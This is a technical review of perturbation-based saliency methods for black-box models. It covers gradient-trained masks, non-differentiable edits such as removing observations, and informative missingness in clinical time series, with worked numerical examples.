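# Explaining black-box models with non-differentiable input edits and evolutionary search

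## Masks, edits and the three places where gradients fail

Perturbation-based explanation is a set of techniques for finding out which parts of an input a machine-learning model's prediction depends on. A researcher changes part of the input, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it suits a *black-box model*, one that a person uses only through its inputs and outputs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write such a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, typically produced by an opaque learning process. Each run of the model on one input is a *query*.

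Many of these techniques produce a saliency explanation, which gives each part of a single input (a pixel, a word, a blood test) a score meant to show how much the prediction depended on it. The scores describe the model, so they can be correct even when the model is badly wrong about the world. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) describes an image classifier that identified horses with unusually high precision because some of the horse pictures in its data carried a copyright tag. A correct saliency map for that classifier marks the tag, and a map that marks the horse instead is false, even though it looks more sensible.

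In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Ivanovs and colleagues date research on such edits to this study, but removing features is an older idea. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) cite work from 2001 and 2009 in which researchers trained a separate model for each subset of the features. They also describe 26 methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results.

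### Masks and objectives

A *mask* $m$ is an array with one number between 0 and 1 for each part of the input. An *edit* is the rule that turns an input $x$ and a mask into a changed input $x'$. The standard edit mixes the original with a *baseline* $b$, a stand-in value such as zero, an average colour or random noise:

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1-m)\cdot b$$

The multiplication is done entry by entry. An entry with $m_i = 1$ keeps its original value, one with $m_i = 0$ takes the baseline value, and one with $m_i = 0.5$ takes the value halfway between the two. This kind of edit is called *value replacement*, and it changes the number in an entry without moving the entry.

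A mask becomes an explanation once somebody has said what a good mask should achieve. Fong and Vedaldi give two answers. The *deletion objective* looks for the smallest part of the input whose replacement brings the score down:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i (1-m_i) + f(x')$$

The *preservation objective* looks for the smallest part that is enough to keep the score up:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \sum_i m_i - f(x')$$

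In both games, $\lambda$ is the size penalty for each entry replaced (in the first) or kept (in the second). Without it, replacing the whole input would usually win the first game, and keeping the whole input would usually win the second.

Take a made-up hospital model with three features: fever, fast pulse and old age, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its risk score is

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.6\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

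The bracket equals 1 if the patient has a fever, a fast pulse or both, so either sign makes the other redundant. A patient with all three features scores 0.9. With a baseline of zero and $\lambda = 0.25$, the eight all-or-nothing masks give these values:

| Mask $m$ | Features kept | Score $f(x')$ | Deletion objective | Preservation objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | all | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
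| (0,1,1) | pulse, age | 0.9 | 1.15 | −0.40 |
| (1,0,1) | fever, age | 0.9 | 1.15 | −0.40 |
| (1,1,0) | fever, pulse | 0.7 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| (0,0,1) | age | 0.3 | **0.80** | −0.05 |
| (0,1,0) | pulse | 0.7 | 1.20 | **−0.45** |
| (1,0,0) | fever | 0.7 | 1.20 | **−0.45** |
| (0,0,0) | none | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The best deletion mask replaces both fever and pulse, because lowering the score requires removing both. The best preservation mask keeps only one of them, and either will do, because one sign is enough to maintain most of the score. Both answers are correct for this model. Fractional masks cannot do better here, because each objective is linear in any single entry of $m$.

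The answer also depends on the penalty $\lambda$. The deletion result holds only for $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3; the optimal mask replaces every feature below that range and none above it. A researcher who edited one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that only age matters, because replacing fever or pulse alone leaves the score at 0.9.

Since the two objectives can disagree, some researchers combine them. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, got their best saliency maps from a weighted combination of both. But they chose those maps by how well each one located the object in the photograph, and the copyright-tag classifier shows why that is a risky measure of whether a map describes the model.

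### How a gradient improves a mask

An input with three features has eight possible all-or-nothing masks. A 224 by 224 image, the size Zeiler and Fergus used, has 50,176 pixels and therefore $2^{50176}$ such masks, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent avoids this search by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if each mask entry increased slightly. It moves every entry a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

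In the hospital example, the gradient of the deletion objective at the half-and-half mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is (0.05, 0.05, −0.05). One full step of gradient descent from there leads to (0.45, 0.45, 0.55) and lowers the objective from 1.025 to 1.016. Further steps end at (0, 0, 1), the best mask in the table. Descent from (1, 1, 1) never reaches that mask, because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current mask. Every component of the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is negative, so a step would raise entries that are already at their maximum, and the mask stays where it is.

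What makes the method attractive is the cost. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for differentiating a neural network, delivers all 50,176 rates in one forward and one backward pass. It works by multiplying rates along a chain. With the standard edit, the deletion gradient for entry $i$ is

$$-\lambda + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'_i}\,(x_i - b_i)$$

The first factor of the product measures how the model's output changes with its input, and the second measures how the edited input changes with the mask. The objective is a third link, which doesn't appear in the product because the score enters the objective directly. Every link must have a derivative, and that derivative must be nonzero often enough to indicate how to change the mask.

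*Gradient-based saliency* includes masks trained in this way, which the next section covers. It also includes an older and simpler practice, which measures each feature's importance by the derivative of the output at the original input. For the hospital patient, those derivatives are 0 for fever, 0 for pulse and 0.2 for age, which is the same mistake as in the one-at-a-time edits. Fong and Vedaldi point out a different flaw. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient cannot explain any particular prediction.

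### The model, the edit and the objective

In papers, "non-differentiable" can refer to a break in any of the three links. The breaks have different causes, and fixing one often does not fix another.

Tree ensembles are the standard example of a break in the model. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree routes an input left or right at fixed thresholds, such as a temperature above 38 degrees. A change from 37.5 to 37.6 alters nothing, so the derivative is zero; at 38 the output jumps. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Haned and colleagues, 2019) replaces each threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, and also smooths the final choice of the top class. Gradient descent can then run on this smoothed copy of the model. A steeper sigmoid matches the original tree more closely but leaves less slope to follow away from the threshold. At 37.5 degrees, where the true tree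 gives "above 38" a value of 0, a sigmoid of steepness 2 gives 0.27, while one of steepness 10 gives 0.007 but has about a sixth of the slope.

This repair requires the thresholds, so few people other than the model's owner can use it. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019), a survey of methods for finding small input changes that alter a prediction, describes a gradient-free alternative. Finding the best such change for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One heuristic therefore solves the problem for a single tree, then starts from that answer and uses Downhill-Simplex, a search that needs only function values, to try to change the remaining trees' predictions too.

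When a service returns only outputs, customers can't access the model's gradient directly, even though the model itself may be perfectly smooth. If the service returns exact scores, a customer can estimate the gradient by changing one mask entry slightly at a time, which takes 50,177 queries for a single step on the image above. On a tree ensemble, this method mostly yields zeros. Many language-model services return less than exact scores. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models of the GPT-5 series. Log-probabilities are the scores a customer would need. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) deal with text-only access by using numerical measures of how similar the new output is to the original.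 Some of these measures gave explanations close to those from the model's own log-probabilities, but they don't provide a gradient.

The edit can block the gradient even when the model is smooth and its weights are public. In the hospital example, a baseline of 0 for fever describes a patient who was examined and had no fever. If nobody took the patient's temperature, the record has no temperature entry at all. An edit that removes the entry is *simulated non-observation*. An entry is either in the record or absent from it, so the edited record cannot change smoothly with the mask. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) trains masks by gradient and excludes such edits by definition, because it requires the edited series to have the same shape as the original and each value to vary differentiably with its mask entry.

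Dropping a word from a sentence is the same kind of edit. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one word of a prompt at a time and records the change in the average log-probability of the model's response to the full prompt. The network and the log-probability are both smooth, but removing a word is a discrete change. For a prompt of 100 words, the test takes only 101 queries, but two redundant words could both score near zero, as fever and pulse did. Testing every pair takes another 4,950 queries, and testing every subset takes about $10^{30}$.

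Smoothing the model does not help here, because a word cannot be partly deleted. Returning to value replacement, with a blank or an average in the word's place, would recover the gradient. But it would change the question from what the model would do without the word to what it would do with a replacement. To keep the original question, a researcher needs a method that scores complete edited inputs, such as sampling many masks or *gradient-free search*, which chooses new candidates using only the scores of earlier ones.

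The third place where gradients fail is the objective. Suppose the hospital system sounds an alarm whenever the score exceeds 0.5, and the researcher wants the smallest edit that silences it. The outcome is now yes or no. Of the eight masks in the table, only (0,0,1) and (0,0,0) stop the alarm. The other six count as equally bad, although their scores range from 0.7 to 0.9. The search can use those scores for guidance until the class changes. Lucic and colleagues do this with gradients, using a loss that pushes down the probability of the original class and switches off when the prediction flips.

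A search can also use the score. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes a best-first search by Martens and Provost that tries removing each feature on its own, picks the removal that moves the score furthest, and adds one feature at a time to that removal until the class flips. It does poorly on the hospital patient. Age moves the score most, so the search removes it first. Removing fever or pulse as well doesn't stop the alarm, so the search ends up removing all three features, though removing fever and pulse would have been enough. According to the paper, the explanations may not be minimal. A later variant, in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), assigns a penalty to each change and tries changes with low penalties first. Both searches need a score, so neither works with a service that returns only the label.

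In real problems, gradients often fail in more than one place. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, looked for the fewest words whose removal changes a classifier's rating of a hotel review. Reviews averaged 120 words, too many to try every combination, and both the edit and the objective are discontinuous. They trained a second network to choose a removal probability for each word. The network sampled a set of words to drop, received a reward, and shifted its probabilities towards the choices that had been rewarded. The reward was one divided by the number of dropped words if the rating changed and zero if it did not, minus a small penalty for scattered choices. The gradient runs through the probabilities, so the method does not need to differentiate the edit or the label.

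The result may reflect the search as well as the classifier. It took more words to change the ratings of a bidirectional LSTM than those of a memory network, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the memory network was the better model. But the network that searched for the words relied on each classifier's internal representations, so the LSTM's longer lists may partly reflect a worse search.

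In *Contimask*, Moebus, Braun and Holz (2025) combined simulated non-observation with *neuroevolution*, another method that works without a gradient. Neuroevolution finds a neural network's weights or structure by varying and selecting candidates instead of by backpropagation. They applied this combination to a sepsis-prediction task in which 90% of the data is missing and whether someone took a measurement can itself carry information about the patient.

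## The case for smooth edits and gradient-trained masks

Moebus and colleagues gave up both smoothly varying edits and gradient-based search. The case for keeping them rests on two claims. The first, which is mostly arithmetic, is that gradient descent can adjust thousands of mask entries together, with an amount of computation that hardly depends on their number. The second is that replacing data with a sensible value teaches a researcher nearly as much as truly removing it would. This claim is empirical, and the evidence for it is better for photographs than for hospital records.

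### Training a mask on a photograph

Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements for the pixels of a photograph: an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the picture. Colour and noise fit the standard edit. With blur, the mask instead sets how far the blurring reaches. Let $x(v)$ be the colour of pixel $v$, and let $g_\sigma$ be a bell-shaped set of weights with width $\sigma$ that add up to 1. The edited pixel is

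$$x'(u) = \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = 10\,(1-m(u))$$

A pixel keeps its colour when $m(u)=1$, where the blur width is zero, and becomes a weighted average of a wide neighbourhood when $m(u)=0$. Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because it removes detail without adding sharp edges, which can themselves change a classifier's output.

The mask they train is much coarser than the picture. It has 28 by 28 entries, and the program enlarges it eightfold to cover 224 by 224 pixels and then smooths it. An optimiser called Adam takes 300 gradient steps to lower

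$$\lambda_1 \sum_i (1-m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |\nabla m_i|^3 + \mathbb{E}_\tau\,[f(x'_\tau)]$$

The first term is the size penalty of the deletion objective. The second penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring mask entries. The third is the class score, averaged over random shifts $\tau$ of the image by up to three pixels. The coarse grid, the smoothness penalty and the shifts all make it harder for the mask to exploit quirks of the classifier, a problem discussed in a later section.

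For a mask with 784 entries, estimating the gradients from outputs alone would take 235,500 queries over the whole run, whereas backpropagation needs only 300 forward and 300 backward passes.

To check the masks, Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the region that each saliency method marked, blurred the box, and recorded how far the class score fell. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average for score drops of both 80% and 99%. Blurring can also expose a bad map. A rival method highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

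In another test, they turned masks trained with blur into on-off masks and used them to edit 5,000 photographs, replacing the masked region with colour, noise and blur in turn. The score dropped quickly with all three, so the region that matters in a photograph does not seem to depend much on what replaces it. This is good support for the second claim, but ordinary photographs have no missing pixels, so the replacements cannot be compared with real missing data.

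### Fixing the area

The weak point of this recipe is the penalty $\lambda$. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a mask's score, size and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks trained with different penalties. The hospital patient shows a further difficulty. Depending on $\lambda$, the best deletion mask replaces three features, two or none, so a researcher who wants to know which single feature is best to replace will never find out by adjusting the penalty. (The answer is age, which brings the score down to 0.7.)

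Fong and colleagues therefore let the researcher fix the share $a$ of the image that the mask keeps, and train the mask only to raise the score. To hold the mask to that size, they sort its entries from smallest to largest and compare the result with a target list $r_a$, in which a share $1-a$ of the entries are zeros and the rest are ones:

$$\max_m \; f(x') - \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

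Suppose the mask should keep one of three features, so the target is (0, 0, 1). The mask (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) sorts to (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), and its squared distance from the target is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.21. Gradient descent on this term pushes the largest entry up and the other two down, so the mask ends up the right size, with entries close to 0 or 1. The formula still has a $\lambda$, but it no longer sets a trade-off, and Fong and colleagues make it as large as the numerics allow.

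Training a mask at each of several sizes then shows the smallest share of the image that keeps the score at a chosen level. The mask of that size is called an *extremal perturbation*. It is useful because finding it also shows that no smaller mask would keep the score that high. But this holds only if the search found the best mask at every size, and gradient descent can miss it. Training starts with everything kept. In the hospital model, only age has a nonzero slope at that point, so the gradient favours keeping age, even though age alone scores 0.3 and fever alone would score 0.7.

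The search seems to do better than that on photographs. Fong and colleagues found that in 98.45% of the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the score never fell as the kept area grew towards the extremal size. If the search often got stuck, the score would probably have fallen more often. The masks also changed markedly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, as they should if they describe that classifier.

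The masks did well in the pointing game, which counts how often a map's peak lies on the named object. These results are less telling, because an accurate map of the copyright-tag classifier would peak on the tag and count as a miss. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, the masks scored 88.0%, compared with 76.3% for plain gradients and 86.6% for Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with gradients. With the ResNet50 network, Grad-CAM scored 90.4% and the masks scored 88.9%.

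Fixing the area also takes more time. Fong and colleagues run 1,600 steps for each of six sizes, or 9,600 steps per photograph, 32 times as many as the 2017 recipe. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, keep the penalties and train the mask on two objectives at once. The part the mask keeps must hold the score up, and the remainder on its own must not. They tested the method by showing a classifier only the top-ranked pixels of 500 photographs, in shares from 5% to 95%. The class probability fell by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.260 for a method they label M-Perturb, apparently Fong and Vedaldi's. Their method takes about a minute per explanation.

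### Replacement values for time series

Nearby pixels usually resemble each other, so a local average is a natural filler for a photograph. It is less obvious that the same trick works for a patient's pulse. Crabbé and van der Schaar carried the fixed-area mask over to time series in a method called Dynamask. Let $x_{t,i}$ be the value of variable $i$ at time $t$. One of their edits blends it with the average of its neighbours in time:

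$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

Here $\mu_{t,i}$ is the plain average of the reading, the $W$ readings before it and the $W$ after it. For pulse readings of 80, 82, 120, 84 and 80 and a window of $W=2$, fully replacing the middle reading changes it from 120 to 89.2, which removes the spike. Their other edits average only past readings or blur along the time axis. The mask may keep a share $a$ of the values, and training looks for the mask that keeps the model's prediction closest to the original.

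They tested Dynamask on artificial data in which the important inputs are known. A hidden state switches back and forth over 200 time steps and determines which of two variables sets the label at each step. A third variable never matters. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, on these data and compared the masks with the inputs that actually mattered. Dynamask's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, scored 0.79. It marked 87% of the entries as important, when only a third were.

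Dynamask lost its lead in precision when *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) closely repeated the experiment. Dynamask's precision, the share of marked entries that truly matter, fell from 0.88 to 0.71, while that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.92. Dynamask instead took the lead in recall, the share of important entries that a method marks. Its recall rose from 0.70 to 0.76, while that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.78 to 0.45. The paper attributes the differences to faults in Dynamask's original code.

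Enguehard also questions the local average. In a series with regular spikes, averaging one of them away changes the input a lot, so a mask may mark an ordinary spike as important. A mask can also miss important readings. If the pulse stays at 120 for the whole window, the average of neighbouring readings is also 120, so the edit changes nothing. The mask can then drop those readings without affecting the model's output, even if the model relied on them.

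Enguehard's own method, ExtremalMask, learns the replacement instead. A second network, NN, reads the series and produces the substitute values:

$$x' = m \cdot x + (1-m)\cdot \mathrm{NN}(x)$$

The mask and this network train together to minimise

$$\lambda_1 \sum |m| + \lambda_2 \sum |\mathrm{NN}(x)| + \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction has moved. The middle term pulls the substitute values towards zero. If it is too weak, the network can copy the input, and the mask no longer has to keep anything. When Enguehard cut $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1, recall on the artificial data collapsed from 0.75 to 0.08.

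The main test on real data uses MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records. A recurrent network uses 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory tests to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. For each method, Enguehard set the 20% highest-ranked values to zero and measured the change in predictions using cross-entropy, which grows as the old and new predictions diverge. The cross-entropy was 0.318 for ExtremalMask and 0.106 for Dynamask.

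The learned replacement contributes little to this result. When Enguehard trained masks with a fixed replacement of zero, the figure was still 0.305. A network that reads the series in only one direction did somewhat better, at 0.344. Since Enguehard's data are normalised, zero is the average over all patients, whereas Dynamask fills in an average from the same patient. Enguehard suspects that many measurements barely change during the 48 hours, in which case the patient's own average reveals most of what the edit should hide. So a well-chosen constant can do nearly as well as a trained network, as the second claim requires, although a badly chosen average can lose most of the effect.

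Zero can be a bad choice as well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, give the example of data in which the series of every class move away from zero at some moment, so that a zero there resembles nothing the model has seen. Their method, ContraLSP, uses the edit

$$x' = m\cdot x + (1-m)\cdot \varphi(x)$$

and trains the network $\varphi$ to make each replacement look like a different kind of sample. The program sorts the replacement series into two clusters by similarity. For each series it computes the average distance $D_{\text{own}}$ to its nearest companions and the average distance $D_{\text{other}}$ to random members of the other cluster. The training loss is

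$$\max(0,\; D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{own}} - 1) + \sum|\varphi(x)|$$

and its first part shrinks as the replacement moves towards the other cluster. That cluster stands in for another class, but only roughly, because the method uses no class labels. Liu and colleagues concede that the replacements may therefore be too weak as counterfactuals. They also changed the mask, which now consists of noisy gates that approximate yes-or-no choices.

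They repeated Enguehard's MIMIC-III test with all of these methods. The last two columns give the cross-entropy after replacing the top-ranked 20% of values, and higher is better:

| Method | What replaces a hidden value during training | Test with the patient's average | Test with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | no mask | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| Dynamask | average of neighbouring times | 0.099 | 0.114 |
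| ExtremalMask | network output, pulled towards zero | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| ContraLSP | network output, pulled towards dissimilar samples | 0.127 | 0.357 |

The two figures for ExtremalMask match Enguehard's to the third decimal. On their version of the hidden-state data, Liu and colleagues also confirmed that ExtremalMask is more precise than Dynamask. They did not confirm its small lead in recall, as Dynamask scored 0.79 and ExtremalMask 0.77. Dynamask's precision was only 0.36 this time, so its results on this kind of task seem to vary a lot with the set-up.

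ContraLSP leads the table, more likely because of its new gates than its steered replacements. On Switch-Feature, another artificial dataset, its recall was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for ExtremalMask. When Liu and colleagues switched off the loss that steers the replacements, recall was still 0.79.

### The explainers of 2026

Recent work has concentrated on keeping the edited series realistic. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, present an extended version of TimeX++, a method that first appeared in 2024. An information bottleneck is a summary that keeps as little of the input as possible while still allowing the prediction. In TimeX++, one network proposes the mask and another, $\psi$, rebuilds the whole series from the input and the mask:

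$$x' = \psi(x, m) \approx m\cdot x + (1-m)\cdot b$$

Here $b$ is background noise drawn from the dataset's distribution. One penalty keeps the rebuilt series near the blend on the right, and another keeps its statistics close to those of real data. The first network learns from a whole training set, so it can produce a mask for a new series in one pass, without running another optimisation.

TimeX++ reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.891 on FreqShapes, an artificial dataset with known answers. Its predecessor TimeX reached 0.832, Integrated Gradients 0.752 and Dynamask 0.220. The order was the same on electrocardiograms, with scores of 0.660, 0.472, 0.418 and 0.328. Integrated Gradients beat Dynamask on all five datasets with known answers, so training a mask does not guarantee a better map than a plain gradient method.

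For datasets with no known correct explanation, Zheng and colleagues hid the top-ranked 10% of each series and measured how well the classifier performed. TimeX++ had the best average rank, but Dynamask won some of the comparisons. On the FreezerRegular sensor data, for example, the classifier scored 0.355 when zeros replaced the values Dynamask chose and 0.377 when they replaced those TimeX++ chose (lower is better). The study didn't test ExtremalMask or ContraLSP, so its results don't show how much the field has gained since 2024.

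Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, move the mask to a different description of the signal. A transform $g$ works out how strong each frequency is at each moment, the mask weakens some of these coefficients, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a signal:

$$x' = g^{-1}(m \cdot g(x))$$

This suits sound and brain recordings, where a pattern may lie in a frequency that no single time step reveals. They tested the method, XACT, on artificial telephone-keypad tones. Each key produces two frequencies in one of ten time frames, mixed with irrelevant tones and noise. On average, 97.0% of XACT's two top-ranked coefficients were correct. The figure was 83.6% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, and 93.3% for FreqRISE, which averages over 10,000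 random masks and needs no gradient.

Results on real recordings were less clear. In one test, Frehr and colleagues restored coefficients in order of importance and tracked the probability of the true class. On sleep recordings, XACT averaged 0.717 and FreqRISE 0.923. They distrust the higher figure because FreqRISE pushes that probability to 0.95 for a classifier that is right only 80% of the time. No method was best on every measure, and they did not include Dynamask, ExtremalMask or ContraLSP. Using the gradient clearly reduces the number of queries here, but it is less certain whether it also finds better masks than random sampling.

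### The entry stays in the record

These edits all leave the input with the same shape as the original. A hidden pixel still has a colour, and a hidden pulse reading still has a number and a time. XACT can alter many time steps at once, but it doesn't remove any.

Even text fits this pattern. Brinner and Zarrieß blend the numbers that represent each word with those of a padding token, a filler symbol that language models learn to ignore. This nearly deletes the word while keeping the edit differentiable, but the padding still occupies the word's place in the sentence.

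In the MIMIC-III experiments, preprocessing builds in the assumption before anyone trains a mask. Hospital staff do not measure everything every hour, so Enguehard fills each gap with the last available value, or with a standard value if there is none. Crabbé and van der Schaar's version of the task has 31 variables over 48 hours, so the model always receives 1,488 numbers, however few were measured. A mask can therefore give a high score to a reading that nobody took. When the edit sets a real reading to zero, the model receives an average reading for that hour. The mask can change an entry's value but cannot remove the entry, so it cannot produce the record of a patient whose pulse nobody checked.

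## The case for removing observations instead of replacing values

Some models make the same prediction whether a nurse found an average pulse or never took one. Using a mask that can only change values loses little for those models. Other models receive a different input in the two cases, and Moebus and colleagues object that the usual edits don't account for the difference. Simulated non-observation removes the measurement and gives the model the input it would have received if nobody had taken that measurement.

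A made-up model shows how much can depend on this choice. It predicts a patient's risk from repeated results of one blood test, where $n$ is the number of tests and $v$ is their mean:

$$\text{risk} = \sigma\big(-3 + 0.9\,n + 0.2\,(v-2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose a patient has had four tests, each with a result of 2.0, the average over all patients. The sum in the brackets is 0.6, so the risk is 0.65.

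| Edit | $n$ | $v$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| replace two results with the average | 4 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| replace two results with zero | 4 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| replace all four results with zero | 4 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| remove one test | 3 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| remove two tests | 2 | 2.0 | 0.23 |

Removing two results cuts the risk by almost two thirds, but replacing them with the average has no effect. The derivative of the risk with respect to each result is only $\tfrac{0.2}{4} \times 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.011$, so a researcher who relied on the gradient would conclude that these tests hardly matter. A different baseline would not make value replacement work here, because the mean would have to fall to −7 to match the effect of removal, and a blood result can't be negative.

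### Gaps that carry information

The number of blood tests doesn't make anybody ill, but it can still be a good predictor, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, use the term *informative missingness* for data in which the missing values and their pattern carry information about the outcome. Let $x$ be the measured values, $r$ the pattern of what staff measured and when, and $y$ the outcome. One way to write the condition is

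$$P(y \mid x, r) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

which means that somebody who already has the values can predict better by also looking at the pattern.

Gaps that arise by pure chance don't have this property. Kidger, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series*, made such gaps on purpose. They took recordings of a pen writing single letters and deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the time points at random. The gaps reveal nothing about the letter, and the model that Kidger and colleagues propose still recognised between 98.6% and 98.8% of the letters at all three levels. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random". (Their plain "missing at random" is a weaker condition, in which the gaps may depend on anything that is in the record.)

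When a measurement is missing from a hospital record, it is usually because somebody decided not to take it. Rosnati and Fortuin (2021), in *MGP-AttTCN*, built a model to predict sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. A clinician told them that the standard practice is to assume a healthy value for anything unmeasured, since a doctor who expected an abnormal value would usually have measured it. They applied this rule to identify sepsis patients in the MIMIC-III records and found 7,936 cases. An earlier scheme, which calculated no organ-failure score if any component was missing, found 1,797. How researchers interpret missing measurements can therefore affect even the labels a model learns from.

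In *Biases in electronic health record data*, the largest study of such patterns cited here, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a patient had had the test, regardless of the result, was significantly associated with survival three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. They then compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing did better than the result for 118 of those.

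White blood cell counts show why removing an observation can work better than replacing its value. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count from a 4 am test, compared with 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count from a 4 pm test and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Replacing the 4 am count with the average changes little because the count is already normal, and the entry still records that somebody ordered a blood test at 4 am.

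A missing test can also be a bad sign. Twenty-two tests were associated with better survival, including cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. Removing one of these from a record might therefore raise a model's estimate of risk, while removing a blood gas test would probably lower it.

The study is limited because Agniel and colleagues used data from 2005 and 2006 and deliberately simple models that each covered one kind of test. It still shows that the data contain a pattern a model could learn, and other work suggests that this pattern is hard to avoid. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. The review *Using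 routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but at least part of it came from more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

A drawback of removal is that it deletes a measurement's value, its time and the fact that it was taken, so a change in the output could be due to any of the three. Also running replacement helps to separate these causes. In the blood-test example, replacing two results with the average has no effect and removing them lowers the risk by 0.41, so the whole effect comes from the number of tests. If the results had been far above average, replacing them would also have changed the risk.

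### What changes when a measurement goes

How to simulate a gap depends on how the model receives one. The simplest models receive only filled-in numbers. If the program that prepares the data fills every gap with the average, removing a measurement is the same as replacing it with the average, and the standard edit from the previous section is exactly right. If the program carries the last reading forward, as Enguehard's does for MIMIC-III, removal is a little different. Suppose staff measured a pulse of 80 at hour 1 and 120 at hour 5, then nothing until hour 9. The model receives 120 for hours 5 to 8. Without the reading at hour 5, it would receive 80 for all four hours, so a mask with a separate entry for each hour would have to change four entries together. Che and colleagues point out that a model given only filled-in numbers cannot distinguish them from real measurements.

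Their own model, GRU-D, has more to go on. It is a recurrent network that carries an internal summary from one step to the next. For every variable at every step it receives an indicator $m_t$, equal to 1 if staff measured the variable and 0 if not. It also receives the time $\delta_t$ since the last measurement. If $s_t$ is the time of step $t$, then

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} s_t - s_{t-1} & \text{if } m_{t-1} = 1\\ s_t - s_{t-1} + \delta_{t-1} & \text{if } m_{t-1} = 0\end{cases}$$

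In place of a missing value, the model uses a blend of the last reading $x_{\text{last}}$ and the average $\bar{x}$ over the training data:

$$\gamma_t\,x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\max(0,\;w\delta_t + b)}$$

Training fits $w$ and $b$ separately for each variable. When $w$ is positive, the weight $\gamma_t$ shrinks as the gap gets longer, and the filled-in value moves from the last reading towards the average. The internal summary decays in a similar way.

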